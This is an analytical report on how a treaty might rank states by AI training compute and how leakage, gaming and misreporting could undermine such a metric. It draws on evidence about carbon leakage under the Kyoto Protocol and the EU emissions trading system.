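# Leakage and gaming of national AI risk metrics

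## What a national AI risk metric measures and what would depend on it

A national AI risk metric is a number meant to measure how much one state contributes to the global risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Its purpose is legal, since a treaty could use it to decide which states carry heavy duties, such as inspections, licences for large training projects or caps on their size, and which carry light ones. The risks at issue, which cross borders, are that people lose control of very capable systems or use them for biological, cyber or military attacks. No treaty currently assigns duties this way, though most of the pieces exist separately in climate law, domestic AI rules and draft AI treaties.

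A national AI risk metric is worth having only if it falls when the risk falls. But a state can also lower the metric without reducing the risk, for instance by letting its companies train their models abroad, and it would then have lighter duties under the treaty.

### Why duties might differ between states

Under the climate law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, every state must help to protect the climate, but not in equal measure. The Rio Declaration of 1992 based this difference on states' different contributions to environmental damage. States disputed that basis until the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion of July 2025, included historical and current emissions among the criteria for differentiating states' duties, along with capabilities and national circumstances. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, thinks the opinion settled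 this dispute but doubts that existing institutions can put the court's answer into practice.

The argument for applying the idea to AI is that the capacity to develop it is concentrated. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes computing power, data and talent as heavily concentrated. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, finds that only a handful of actors, in the United States, China and Europe, have everything needed to develop frontier models, the most capable models of their time. If nearly all of the risk originates in a few places, inspecting everyone else uses money and intrudes on sovereignty while adding very little safety. Stauffacher's precedent is banking, where regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis to require extra capital and closer supervision for banks whose failure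 would endanger the whole system, and left other banks to national rules. Regulators identify those banks by their size and by judging how complex, connected and replaceable each one is.

Stauffacher, however, would attach duties to AI systems rather than rank states. The duties would depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it, because rivals can more easily agree to a rule that applies identically to American, Chinese and European models. Burdens would still fall unequally on states, since few have systems above the capability threshold, but nobody would need to calculate a national total.

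Another objection comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they call for a worldwide ban on training above a fixed size. They think a halt has to cover all countries, because a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years. If they are right, the dangerous training will eventually happen in the tier of lightly bound states.

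A treaty could instead hold all its members to the same cap and vary only their inspection, reporting and payment duties. This seems the most defensible version of the idea, but much would still depend on the metric. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own agreement would bring forgone benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and a risk that verification leaks sensitive information. A state that could escape even part of this by reporting a lower figure would have a strong reason to try. Stauffacher expects most countries to reject a binding regime unless it comes with access to computing power and open models, and the metric might also determine who has to provide them.

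### Compute and its units

Most of the proposals measure AI activity by compute, the amount of computation it uses. A model is a very large set of numerical parameters, and a training run adjusts those parameters using data. Developers usually begin with one long run on broad data, called pre-training, and follow it with shorter rounds of fine-tuning. The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a run's compute is its total number of FLOPs.

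FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, while FLOP measures the total compute used, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. A training run of 4×10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.1 million chip-weeks, or 100,000 of these chips for 21 weeks. At half the rated speed, the same number of chips takes 42 weeks.

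A compute stock is the capacity of the chips available to a state or a company at a given moment. Analysts can express it in FLOP per second, but because chips differ so much, they often convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025. A stock measures what a state could train, which can differ greatly from the training FLOP it has used, because the same chips also answer users' requests. For a widely used model, answering requests can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

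Heim and Koessler give the standard defence of counting the operations used to train a model when the worry is about harm. Scaling laws are empirical regularities that link a model's training compute to the size of its errors, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure. Heim and Koessler also say that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a great deal of it worry nobody and some small models could be dangerous.

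They conclude from this that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that it generally should not determine on its own which safeguards a developer must adopt. This is awkward for a national metric, because a treaty that based duties directly on a FLOP total would give compute a larger role than two of its main defenders think it should have.

Training compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a developer eighteen months from now can use 10^26 FLOP to match a model that takes 4×10^26 FLOP today, and a country's total training compute can stay flat while its models become far more capable.

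### The five parts of a metric

A metric has five parts: the quantity it measures, the rule that attributes activity to states, the period it covers, the schedule that sets states' duties based on the result, and the source of the data. Negotiators could change any one of these without changing the others.

The quantity measured might be training FLOP, a compute stock, spending, or the number of models that pass some capability test. Even training FLOP can be defined in different ways. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, in the largest case they had found as of 2024, about 14%. Yet they also report that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as five to twenty times more training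 compute would, so a small share of the FLOP can account for a large share of the risk. Adding up FLOP across runs also distorts the metric, because scaling laws concern the compute behind one model. A hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP produce the same national total as a single run of 10^26 but do not pose the same danger.

A company based in one country can train a model on rented chips that are located in a second country and owned by a firm from a third, so it is not obvious which country's total should include the training run. The attribution rule determines this, and it could be based on where the chips are, who owns them, who developed the model or who uses it.

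A metric also needs a period, which can be one year, everything since some starting date, or a single day if the metric measures a stock. In climate law, the same dispute is known as historical responsibility. For AI, a one-year window would leave out a dangerous model that a company trained fourteen months ago and still sells, but a cumulative total never falls, so no state could ever return to lighter duties.

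The schedule can be a single threshold, a set of tiers, or a sliding scale on which duties grow with the number. Scher and colleagues use tiers, though for individual training runs. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, runs from there to 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are prohibited. Any sharp increase in duties gives those just above the threshold a reason to get just below it. Regulators of large banks make the increase less sharp by using judgement alongside the numbers, but this leads to arguments about the judgement.

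The last element of the metric is the source of its data. The party that knows the figure best usually has a stake in it. Under the EU's AI Act, the company itself notifies the European Commission when its model crosses the threshold. A treaty could rely on such declarations, on totals that governments compile, on outside estimates, or on a mixture.

### Thresholds in force and on paper

The one international convention on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, offers little basis for a national metric. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, note that it focuses less on risks from the most advanced models and makes exceptions for private actors, national security and everything that happens before deployment. They would prefer a new framework convention, a treaty that begins with general obligations and leaves the details to later protocols. A national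 metric would fit naturally into such a protocol, but any figure in FLOP would lose its meaning if the protocol took as long as the climate agreements did. They point out that the Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after its parent convention on climate change, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after.

Existing law is domestic, applies to single models and binds companies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 in the United States used the same threshold until President Trump revoked the order on taking office. An earlier Californian bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

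Draft treaties go further, and their limits vary widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed two thresholds, a Moratorium Threshold that states agree not to cross and a Danger Threshold that triggers regulation. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in four proposals from 2025: Scher and colleagues' agreement, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table compares these limits with the domestic rules and Stauffacher's 2026 proposal.

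| Rule or proposal | Status | Training compute per model | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | law | 10^25 FLOP | notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | law | 10^26 FLOP | transparency and incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked | 10^26 FLOP | notification, test results, security of the model |
| Scher and colleagues | proposal | 10^22 / 10^24 FLOP | monitoring / ban |
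| Al Ramiah and colleagues | proposal | 10^25 FLOP | ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | proposal | 10^25 / 10^27 FLOP | licence / ban |
| Aguirre | proposal | 10^25 / 10^27 FLOP | licence / ban |
| Stauffacher | proposal | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, plus demonstrated capability | binding international duties |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train. Their limit would have made it illegal, but none of the other rules and proposals in the table would have covered it on training compute alone. Three of the drafts also restrict hardware. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence starting at 10^17 FLOP per second and Aguirre at 10^18, or roughly 320 and 3,200 A100s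 at rated speed.

None of these numbers is a national metric, because each applies to a model or a cluster of chips. A treaty of the kind discussed here would have to add such numbers up by state, and it can't count on every state taking part. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), which asks how a cap on training compute might one day end, assumes that the NATO members and China sign it and that some states outside keep a much smaller but still appreciable ability to develop frontier models. Finke expects the signatories to comply mainly to protect their reputation.

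### An example with three states

Suppose a treaty uses the simplest possible metric, which is the total training FLOP attributed to each state in a year. The attribution rule is territorial, so a training run counts towards the state where the chips are located. Each government adds up its developers' reports and declares the total. The treaty's schedule has one threshold, and heavy duties apply to any state whose total exceeds 3.5×10^26 FLOP (an invented figure).

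| State | Training on its territory in the year | Share of the three-state total | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^26 FLOP: developer X's main run of 4×10^26 and other runs of 1×10^26 | 79% | heavy |
| B, lightly regulated | 0.5×10^26 FLOP | 8% | light |
| C, home of developer Y | 0.8×10^26 FLOP | 13% | light |

Only A carries the heavy duties, which seems right at first glance because A hosts nearly four-fifths of the training. The drafts differ on whether X's main run should happen at all. The run is 400 times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, but Miotti and colleagues would allow it with a licence.

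X's main run alone puts A over the threshold, so A's duties would stay the same even if every other run there stopped. A exceeds the threshold by only 1.5×10^26 FLOP, well under half the compute of that run, so A would fall below the threshold without it. Where X trains therefore determines which state, if any, has the heavy duties.

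## Leakage, gaming, misreporting and honest reduction

Suppose A's total in the three-state example falls from 5×10^26 to 1×10^26 FLOP in the year after the treaty takes effect, so that A leaves the heavy tier. The drop equals the size of developer X's main run and could have happened in four ways.

- X cancelled the run. Less training took place, which makes this an honest reduction.
- X did the run in B instead. This is leakage, a rise in the risky activity outside the states bound by a duty, caused by that duty.
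- X did the run in A, but arranged it so that the treaty's rules leave it out of A's total. This is gaming, which covers lawful changes that lower the measured number without a matching fall in the risk it stands for. Chip makers have gamed export limits in a similar way, by designing chips that fall just below them.
- X did the run in A as before, and A's government declared 1×10^26 FLOP anyway. This is misreporting, which means declaring a figure that differs from what the metric's own rules would give, by intent or by carelessness.

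Read literally, the definitions of leakage and gaming overlap, since moving a run abroad is lawful and also lowers A's number. It is clearer to use "leakage" when the computation happens elsewhere and "gaming" when the rules count less of it. Leakage can also occur without anyone trying to evade the treaty. If X trains less, the chips it would have rented become cheaper, and a company in B that has never heard of the treaty may rent them. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, describes the same effect in fuel markets, where the world price falls when some countries cut their demand, and other countries may then burn more.

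### The leakage rate

The IPCC defines carbon leakage as a ratio, and the same ratio works for training compute:

leakage rate = rise in training outside the bound states ÷ fall in training inside them

Only A has heavy duties in the example, so "inside" means A. If X gives up its main run because of the duty and instead trains a model in B with a quarter of the compute, A's total falls by 4×10^26 FLOP, B's rises by 1×10^26, and the leakage rate is 25%. Worldwide training compute still falls by 3×10^26 FLOP. If X moves the whole run to B, the leakage rate is 100% and worldwide training compute does not change.

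Only changes that happen because of the duty count as leakage. The International Energy Agency's definition, quoted in CEESE's *Carbon leakage*, likewise counts only changes that result from the policy, both in the rise outside and in the fall inside. The right comparison is therefore between a year with the duty and the same year without it, but nobody can observe the year without it. If B's training would have grown by 0.6×10^26 FLOP anyway, only 0.4×10^26 of its rise is leakage. The true rate is then 10%, though a simple before-and-after comparison gives 25%.

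The rate can also be below 0% or above 100%. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* treats leakage as a change that can be positive or negative. AI leakage would be negative if, for example, B's developers also trained less because they had been building on A's models. For carbon, the IPCC says a rate above 100% would mean that action in one region increases emissions worldwide, but it cites studies suggesting that real conditions make this unlikely.

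### Falls that exist only on paper

Gaming and misreporting need a different formula, because they open a gap between the number and the activity within a single state:

unexplained share = (reported fall − actual fall in the state's training) ÷ reported fall

If X's run stays in A and the government leaves it out of its report, the reported fall is 4×10^26 FLOP, the actual fall is zero, and the unexplained share is 100%. Suppose instead that training in A actually falls by 3×10^26, while X shifts another 1×10^26 into generating synthetic training data, which this treaty's rules don't count. A again reports a fall of 4×10^26, and the unexplained share is 25%.

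When X moves the whole run to B, however, training in A actually falls by the full 4×10^26. The unexplained share is zero and the leakage rate is 100%. A and B can both declare their totals truthfully, and an inspector who checked every chip in A would find nothing wrong. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives a similar example for carbon. A Dutch carbon price cuts emissions from Dutch power stations by one tonne, but the Netherlands then imports more electricity, and power stations elsewhere in the European carbon market emit one tonne more. Leakage is again 100%, and everyone's accounts are accurate.

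If the duty caused the actual fall in A, the two formulas combine:

fall in the world's training = reported fall × (1 − unexplained share) × (1 − leakage rate)

If A reports a fall of 4×10^26 FLOP and both rates are 25%, the world's training compute falls by 2.25×10^26 FLOP, a little over half the reported amount. Better auditing can reduce the unexplained share but not the leakage rate.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

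The best-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a restatement. McIntyre (2000) credits Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin, with this shorter and more general form. Charles Goodhart, a former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, originally wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his version in full.

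Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes Britain's troublesome experience after the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971. The regularity he had in mind was the link between the money supply and prices and economic activity, which Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, says was fairly stable until the authorities tried to steer the economy by it. According to an encyclopaedia entry that McIntyre quotes, the link broke down because financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of assets. AI developers can similarly devise new ways of producing a capable model.

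Davies concludes that policymakers should target the thing they care about, not something related that is easier to measure. Temperature, for example, remains a good measure even when a thermostat targets it. This advice is hard to follow for AI because nobody can read a model's risk the way one reads a thermometer. National metrics have a further problem, because the treaty is concerned with the world's risk, and even a flawless measurement of A's contribution would fall when X moved its run to B.

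Campbell's law also holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. For example, police forces judged on the share of crimes they solve can raise that share by not recording crimes that are hard to solve, which then go uninvestigated. A treaty metric could do similar damage if it pushed the largest training runs from states with experienced inspectors to states with none.

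Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four kinds. Regressional failure can occur even when nobody is trying to evade the metric. A proxy is the true quantity plus some error, so the states with the lowest numbers will tend to include those whose risk the metric understates, and no choice of proxy prevents this. Extremal failure happens when pressure on the proxy creates conditions in which its old relationship to the true quantity no longer holds. In causal failure, the regulator's intervention changes the relationship, as when someone builds so many windmills that the model of wind speeds used to place them stops being accurate. Adversarial failure comes from other parties pursuing their own goals. The standard story is that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

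Every method of avoiding a treaty's duties is adversarial in this sense, because developers and states want light duties, while the treaty is meant to keep risk low. The methods differ in what the developer or state changes.

| Route | What changes | Name | Kind of adversarial failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a run to another state | where the chips doing the work are | leakage | uses a factor, location, that mattered little before the treaty |
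| Splitting a run between states | how much of the run each state hosts | leakage and gaming | uses location, and the threshold as well |
| Distilling a foreign model | how much compute a given capability takes | gaming | extremal |
| Choosing a favourable counting convention | which operations count | gaming | manipulates the metric directly |
| Declaring a false figure | the declaration alone | misreporting | manipulates the metric directly |

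Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is extremal because the evidence linking compute to capability comes mostly from models whose developers had no legal reason to keep their compute low. Developers who have such a reason will favour the methods for which the link is weakest.

### Four hard cases

Suppose X moves its main run to B because electricity is cheap there, and would have done so without any treaty. The move isn't leakage, because the duty caused neither the fall in A nor the rise in B. Real decisions rarely have a single cause. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes that production and investment can shift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as growing demand in other regions, and the London School of Economics adds trade tariffs, transport costs, exchange rates and political stability. If cheap electricity wasn't quite enough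 and the duty tipped the decision, the whole move is leakage, because X would otherwise have stayed. Only X knows which it was, and it has a strong incentive to cite electricity prices. A is in the light tier either way, so preventing this requires changing the treaty's rule that attributes runs to states, and investigating X's motives won't help.

Suppose the duty drives X's run to a state with light treaty duties but strict domestic law, where X has to test the model more thoroughly and guard it better than it would have in A. The leakage rate in FLOP is 100%, which overstates how much of the risk moved. A later IPCC glossary defines leakage as a displacement of the environmental impact, which for AI would mean measuring it in risk. For carbon, measuring emissions or impact gives nearly the same rate, because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it comes from. The risk from a training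 run, however, depends on where it happens. If moving X's run halves its risk, the leakage rate measured in risk is 50%, and if the new host is so lax that the risk rises by half, the rate is 150%. A rate above 100% seems unlikely for carbon, but in AI it could happen with a single run and no increase in compute.

Distillation produces the opposite error. Developer Y in C used 0.8×10^26 FLOP last year. Suppose this year it trains on the outputs of X's model, uses 0.2×10^26 FLOP, and ends up with a model just as capable as the one it would otherwise have built. C's training compute has fallen, no other state's has risen, and C declares the correct figure, so both formulas give zero. But if the new model is as dangerous as the old one would have been, this is gaming by definition, even if Y distilled only to save money. It is an honest reduction only to the extent that the model is less dangerous.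 The classification therefore depends entirely on whether distilled models match their teachers, which is an empirical question.

A state can also count in a lawful but flattering way. According to the IPCC's glossary, accounting rules can significantly influence the emissions a country calculates. The same is true of training compute, since a treaty could count fine-tuning or leave it out. A state that picks the narrower reading is gaming if the treaty permits either, but misreporting if the treaty requires fine-tuning to be counted. The effect may be small. Even if fine-tuning added 14% to every run in A, as in Heim and Koessler's largest case, leaving it out would only bring A's total from 5×10^26 down to about 4.4×10^26 FLOP, still well above the threshold of 3.5×10^26. The same omission would bring a state that starts at 3.8×10^26 under the threshold. The unexplained share would reveal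 a switch from one convention to the other, but it would miss a state that used the narrow convention from the start, because that state would never report a fall that needed explaining.

### Does avoidance make differentiated duties pointless?

The general argument that it does has five premises.

1. Heavy duties cost states and developers enough that they look for a way out.
2. They have a way out that costs them less than the duties.
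3. This way out leaves the world's risk about where it was.
4. Treaty bodies can't detect it, or can't charge the activity to the right state.
5. No redesign of the metric would close it at an acceptable cost.

If all five conditions hold for the same route, giving some states heavier duties does little or nothing to reduce global risk. If any one condition fails, that route doesn't undermine the duties, though another route still may.

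Carbon leakage is the main evidence on premise 1, because climate policy has imposed unequal costs on mobile industries for years and economists have measured how much moved. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) define evasion as moving an activity to a less regulated place while still hoping to serve the original market. They consider it relatively rare, even for companies with digital products, partly because companies know that governments can respond.

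Premise 2 depends on what it costs in practice to move a run, split it or distil a model. Lancieri and colleagues argue that evasion is cheaper for intangible products, and give an example close to AI training. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and so avoided copyright liability in the EU while Europeans could still use Google Books. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction and move computation offshore. Both papers give reasons to think relocation would be attractive, but neither measures how much of it would happen.

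The evidence on distillation also bears on premise 3, as does the safety practice of the states that receive the runs. The premise is weaker if all members share a cap on individual runs, because X would then escape A's inspections by moving to B but would still be subject to the cap.

Premise 4 concerns how reliable developers' and governments' figures are, how they are independently checked, and whether a run is counted against the territory, the owner, the developer or the user. Governments can apply their laws across borders when they want to. Lancieri and colleagues write that the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after a court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe. The EU's AI Act covers providers based elsewhere if their systems affect the EU market. It is uncertain whether EU copyright law applies to training done abroad, however, which gives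 companies a reason to train outside the EU. Host governments may not want to help. In Lancieri and colleagues' account, Ireland gained jobs and exports from technology companies and had growing reason to cater to them, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. B's government would be in the same position with X's data centre.

The relevant evidence for premise 5 is how well different thresholds, default values and combinations of measures withstand leakage and gaming. Faivre and Cen show that data centres' response to a tax depends on what is taxed. Taxing the electricity they use encourages them to use less, while taxing the capacity they reserve encourages steadier demand. Likewise, a metric based on chip stocks would encourage different kinds of avoidance from one based on training FLOP, and some kinds may be much harder to carry out.

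At a leakage rate of 25%, three-quarters of the fall in A is real, so "pointless" overstates what the formulas describe. But a threshold can make a modest amount of leakage very damaging. X can free A from the heavy duties by moving only part of its run. If X moves 1.5×10^26 FLOP to B, A's total falls to 3.5×10^26 and B's rises to 2×10^26, and neither exceeds the threshold. No state then has heavy duties, although the world's training is unchanged. Moving the entire run would put B at 4.5×10^26 and into the heavy tier, but only once the annual totals were in, and a run of 21 weeks could be over by then.

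## What is known about carbon leakage

X's move to B is invented, but climate policy has given real companies similar reasons to move for about twenty years. Some countries charge factories and power stations for the carbon they emit, while others charge little or nothing. Economists have tried to estimate how much of the emissions moved from the first group to the second.

*The impact of climate legislation on trade-related carbon emissions, 1997–2017* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2021) reports that nearly three decades of analysis have produced little consensus on the size of carbon leakage, or even on whether it is positive, although a systematic review it cites counted over 400 relevant studies. Still, the results follow a rough pattern. Models usually predict moderate leakage, while studies of actual outcomes mostly find little. Some of the clearest exceptions involve companies that already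 had somewhere else to produce.

### How emissions leak

Carbon leakage happens most quickly when production moves abroad. A cement company with kilns in Germany and Morocco can respond to a German carbon price by producing more in Morocco and less in Germany. A company with kilns only in Germany may lose customers to a foreign rival, which also moves emissions abroad.

Leakage can also happen through new investment. A company might keep its German kiln until it wears out and then build the replacement in Morocco. German output may not change for years, so researchers with only a few years of data can miss this leakage.

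Leakage through the fuel market doesn't require any company to move. Lower demand in the regulated countries makes fuel cheaper for the rest. Eskander and Fankhauser note that this only happens if the regulated countries are large enough to affect the world price.

A carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad, making leakage negative. For example, a company that develops a cleaner process because of a carbon price at home may install it in its foreign plants too. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) model a single multinational whose leakage depends on two elasticities: how easily it can replace European emissions with emissions elsewhere, and how sharply its customers cut back when its prices rise. Leakage is positive only if the first elasticity is larger. Otherwise, higher prices reduce the company's worldwide sales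 enough that its plants outside Europe emit less as well.

When the model includes clean technology, leakage no longer has to rise steadily with the carbon price. At a very low price, cleaner equipment isn't worth buying, and a little leakage occurs. At a moderate price, the company buys the equipment and uses it everywhere, so foreign emissions can fall. At a very high price, too little production remains in Europe to justify the investment, and leakage returns. If this is right, a leakage rate measured under mild rules can't be scaled up to predict leakage under strict ones.

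### What the models predict

Most predictions of carbon leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which are sets of equations for supply and demand across several regions. A modeller simulates the world economy with a carbon price in some regions, simulates it again without one, and compares the emissions. The second simulation is needed because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the policy.

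According to Eskander and Fankhauser, the typical result is a leakage rate of 5 to 30%, but suitable assumptions can make it close to zero, negative or above 100%. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) lists leakage predictions for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Most are between 5 and 40%, but one, by Babiker, is 130%.

Babiker's model allowed for increasing returns to scale, so costs in unregulated countries fell as producers there grew. Predicted leakage is also higher when buyers don't care where a product was made. It rises further if the regulated producers were the cleaner ones, because making a tonne of steel then causes more emissions after production moves than before. These effects are all reasonable to include, but the modeller chooses how strong they are. The spread from 5% to 130% therefore mostly reflects disagreement about assumptions, and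 narrowing it requires observed outcomes.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol is the nearest precedent for a treaty with tiered duties. It set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, but none for developing countries such as China and India. The United States refused to ratify it, arguing that the treaty would put American industry at an unfair disadvantage.

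Aichele and Felbermayr tested whether the Kyoto Protocol shifted emissions by estimating the carbon emitted in making traded goods, including emissions from domestic suppliers, such as the power station that provides an aluminium smelter's electricity. Their data cover trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them, to see whether trade changed when one partner had a Kyoto target and the other did not.

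Countries did not receive Kyoto targets at random, and a country with green voters might have both joined Kyoto and changed what it imports. Aichele and Felbermayr controlled for this by including a separate effect for each country in each year. These effects account for any reason a country had for committing when it did, so the remaining evidence comes from differences between its trading partners.

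In Aichele and Felbermayr's main estimates, a committed country's imports from an uncommitted one contained about 8% more carbon than they would have without the commitment. The effect was strong in basic metals and in paper and pulp, but wood products seemed unaffected. The 8% estimate is not very stable. It drops to about 2%, which they treat as a lower bound, when they look at year-to-year changes, and to about 3% when they leave out China and the formerly communist countries.

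The 8% is the increase in carbon imports, whereas a leakage rate divides that increase, in tonnes, by the fall in emissions at home. Suppose a committed country's imports from uncommitted countries contained 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the Protocol raised this to 108 million. If the Protocol cut the country's own emissions by 80 million tonnes, the leakage rate is 10%. If it cut them by only 8 million, the rate is 100%. Aichele and Felbermayr say they cannot calculate the rate because they have no reliable estimate of how much Kyoto reduced emissions at home.

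About half of the 8% may not be leakage. In separate estimates for importers and exporters, which had weaker controls for self-selection, committed countries imported only about 2% more carbon, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their exports changed more, falling by about 10% and becoming about 8% less carbon-intensive. The fall in exports may well be leakage. But cleaner exports are what the Protocol was meant to achieve, and they widen the measured gap between committed and uncommitted countries just as leakage would.

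### Europe's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires more than 10,000 power stations and industrial plants to hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit. The EU caps the number of allowances, and companies can buy and sell them, so the market sets a carbon price.

Early studies found no carbon leakage from the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS). Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for it in trade flows, measured by both value and embodied carbon, and found no evidence. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise studies of aluminium, cement and steel that also found no evidence of leakage. They also cite a study of French manufacturers in which regulated firms cut their emissions by 8 to 12% without losing jobs or value added, which suggests that the firms made production cleaner rather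 than moving it elsewhere.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' own study is a harder test, because they chose the companies most able to leave. From 2007 to 2014, they followed 1,122 multinationals that report emissions by region, 261 of which owned plants covered by the European system. If regulated companies were shifting emissions abroad, Europe's share of their worldwide emissions should have fallen relative to the same share at the other companies. It didn't, even in the sectors that the European Commission considers most at risk. The estimates rule out a leakage rate above 14%, and regulated companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe.

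This covers only emissions that move within a company, so a steelmaker losing orders to an independent Turkish rival would not count as leakage. The results on investment are less reassuring. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite an Italian study that found the system slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on production in existing ones. A German study also found more investment abroad, but mostly by a small group of firms that can move most easily because they have relatively little capital tied up in plant.

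Carbon was very cheap during the years these early studies cover. An allowance cost less than €10 until the end of 2017, and the price then rose about tenfold, to almost €100 in 2022, according to Kuin's (2024) master's thesis, *Does the European Emission Trading System Cause Carbon Leakage?* Studies with later data have begun to find signs of leakage. Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, conclude that the system raised the carbon content of the EU's imports and lowered that of its exports. The net effect was a moderate increase in the carbon embodied in the EU's trade.

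Kuin found that a €100 rise in the allowance price was associated with an increase of about 18% in imports and a similar fall in exports. For sectors on the Commission's official list of those at risk of leakage, the figure was about 26%. Kuin calls this a correlation because the method cannot separate the effect of the carbon price from that of the general decline of European industry. Some of the estimates lose significance without the years 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic and an energy crisis disrupted trade.

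One result points the other way. *Does Common Carbon Pricing Reorient Trade?*, by De Santis, Guerriero and colleagues, uses data from 1995 to 2020 and finds that imports between members of the European system rose by about 11 to 33% relative to trade with non-participants. If carbon costs simply drove buyers to unregulated suppliers, trade between members should have fallen in relative terms. De Santis and colleagues suggest that sharing a carbon price makes policy more predictable for both sides, which can outweigh the extra cost.

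Leakage rates also vary widely around the average. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimates them for individual manufacturing sectors in individual countries. The median rate is about 3%, but the average is 14%, because a minority of cases, such as basic metals and small open economies, have much higher rates. An AI treaty would focus on a handful of developers, so the departure of the largest one would matter a great deal even if the typical company stayed.

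### Companies with somewhere to go

Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, found carbon leakage within multinationals, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did not. They located almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals with operations in Europe, and used emissions maps to track emissions around those sites from 2010 to 2019. The sample includes 11 HeidelbergCement subsidiaries in eight African countries.

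The simplest comparison uses the carbon tax that France introduced in 2014 and Germany did not. Afterwards, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries in Africa grew by about 2.4% more than emissions around German-owned ones. A broader comparison covers the full set of companies and uses each one's exposure to carbon prices across Europe, based on where its assets were before 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure raised emissions at African subsidiaries by just over 2%, and by more in countries with weaker environmental rules.

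The companies' accounts show a similar pattern. Companies facing higher carbon prices invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment did not change significantly. Hardly any of the redirected investment went to European countries with lower carbon prices, possibly because companies expected those prices to catch up. If so, companies choose where to invest partly by the rules they expect there in future.

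These results conflict less with the earlier study than they seem to. In an invented example, a company emits 10 million tonnes a year in Europe and 0.5 million in Africa. A carbon price cuts its European emissions by 10%, or 1 million tonnes, and raises its African emissions by 2%, or 10,000 tonnes. The leakage rate to Africa is then 1%, far too low for Dechezleprêtre and colleagues to detect. Känzig and colleagues also cover later years and include national carbon taxes. However, their maps show emissions near a subsidiary, some of which may come from its neighbours.

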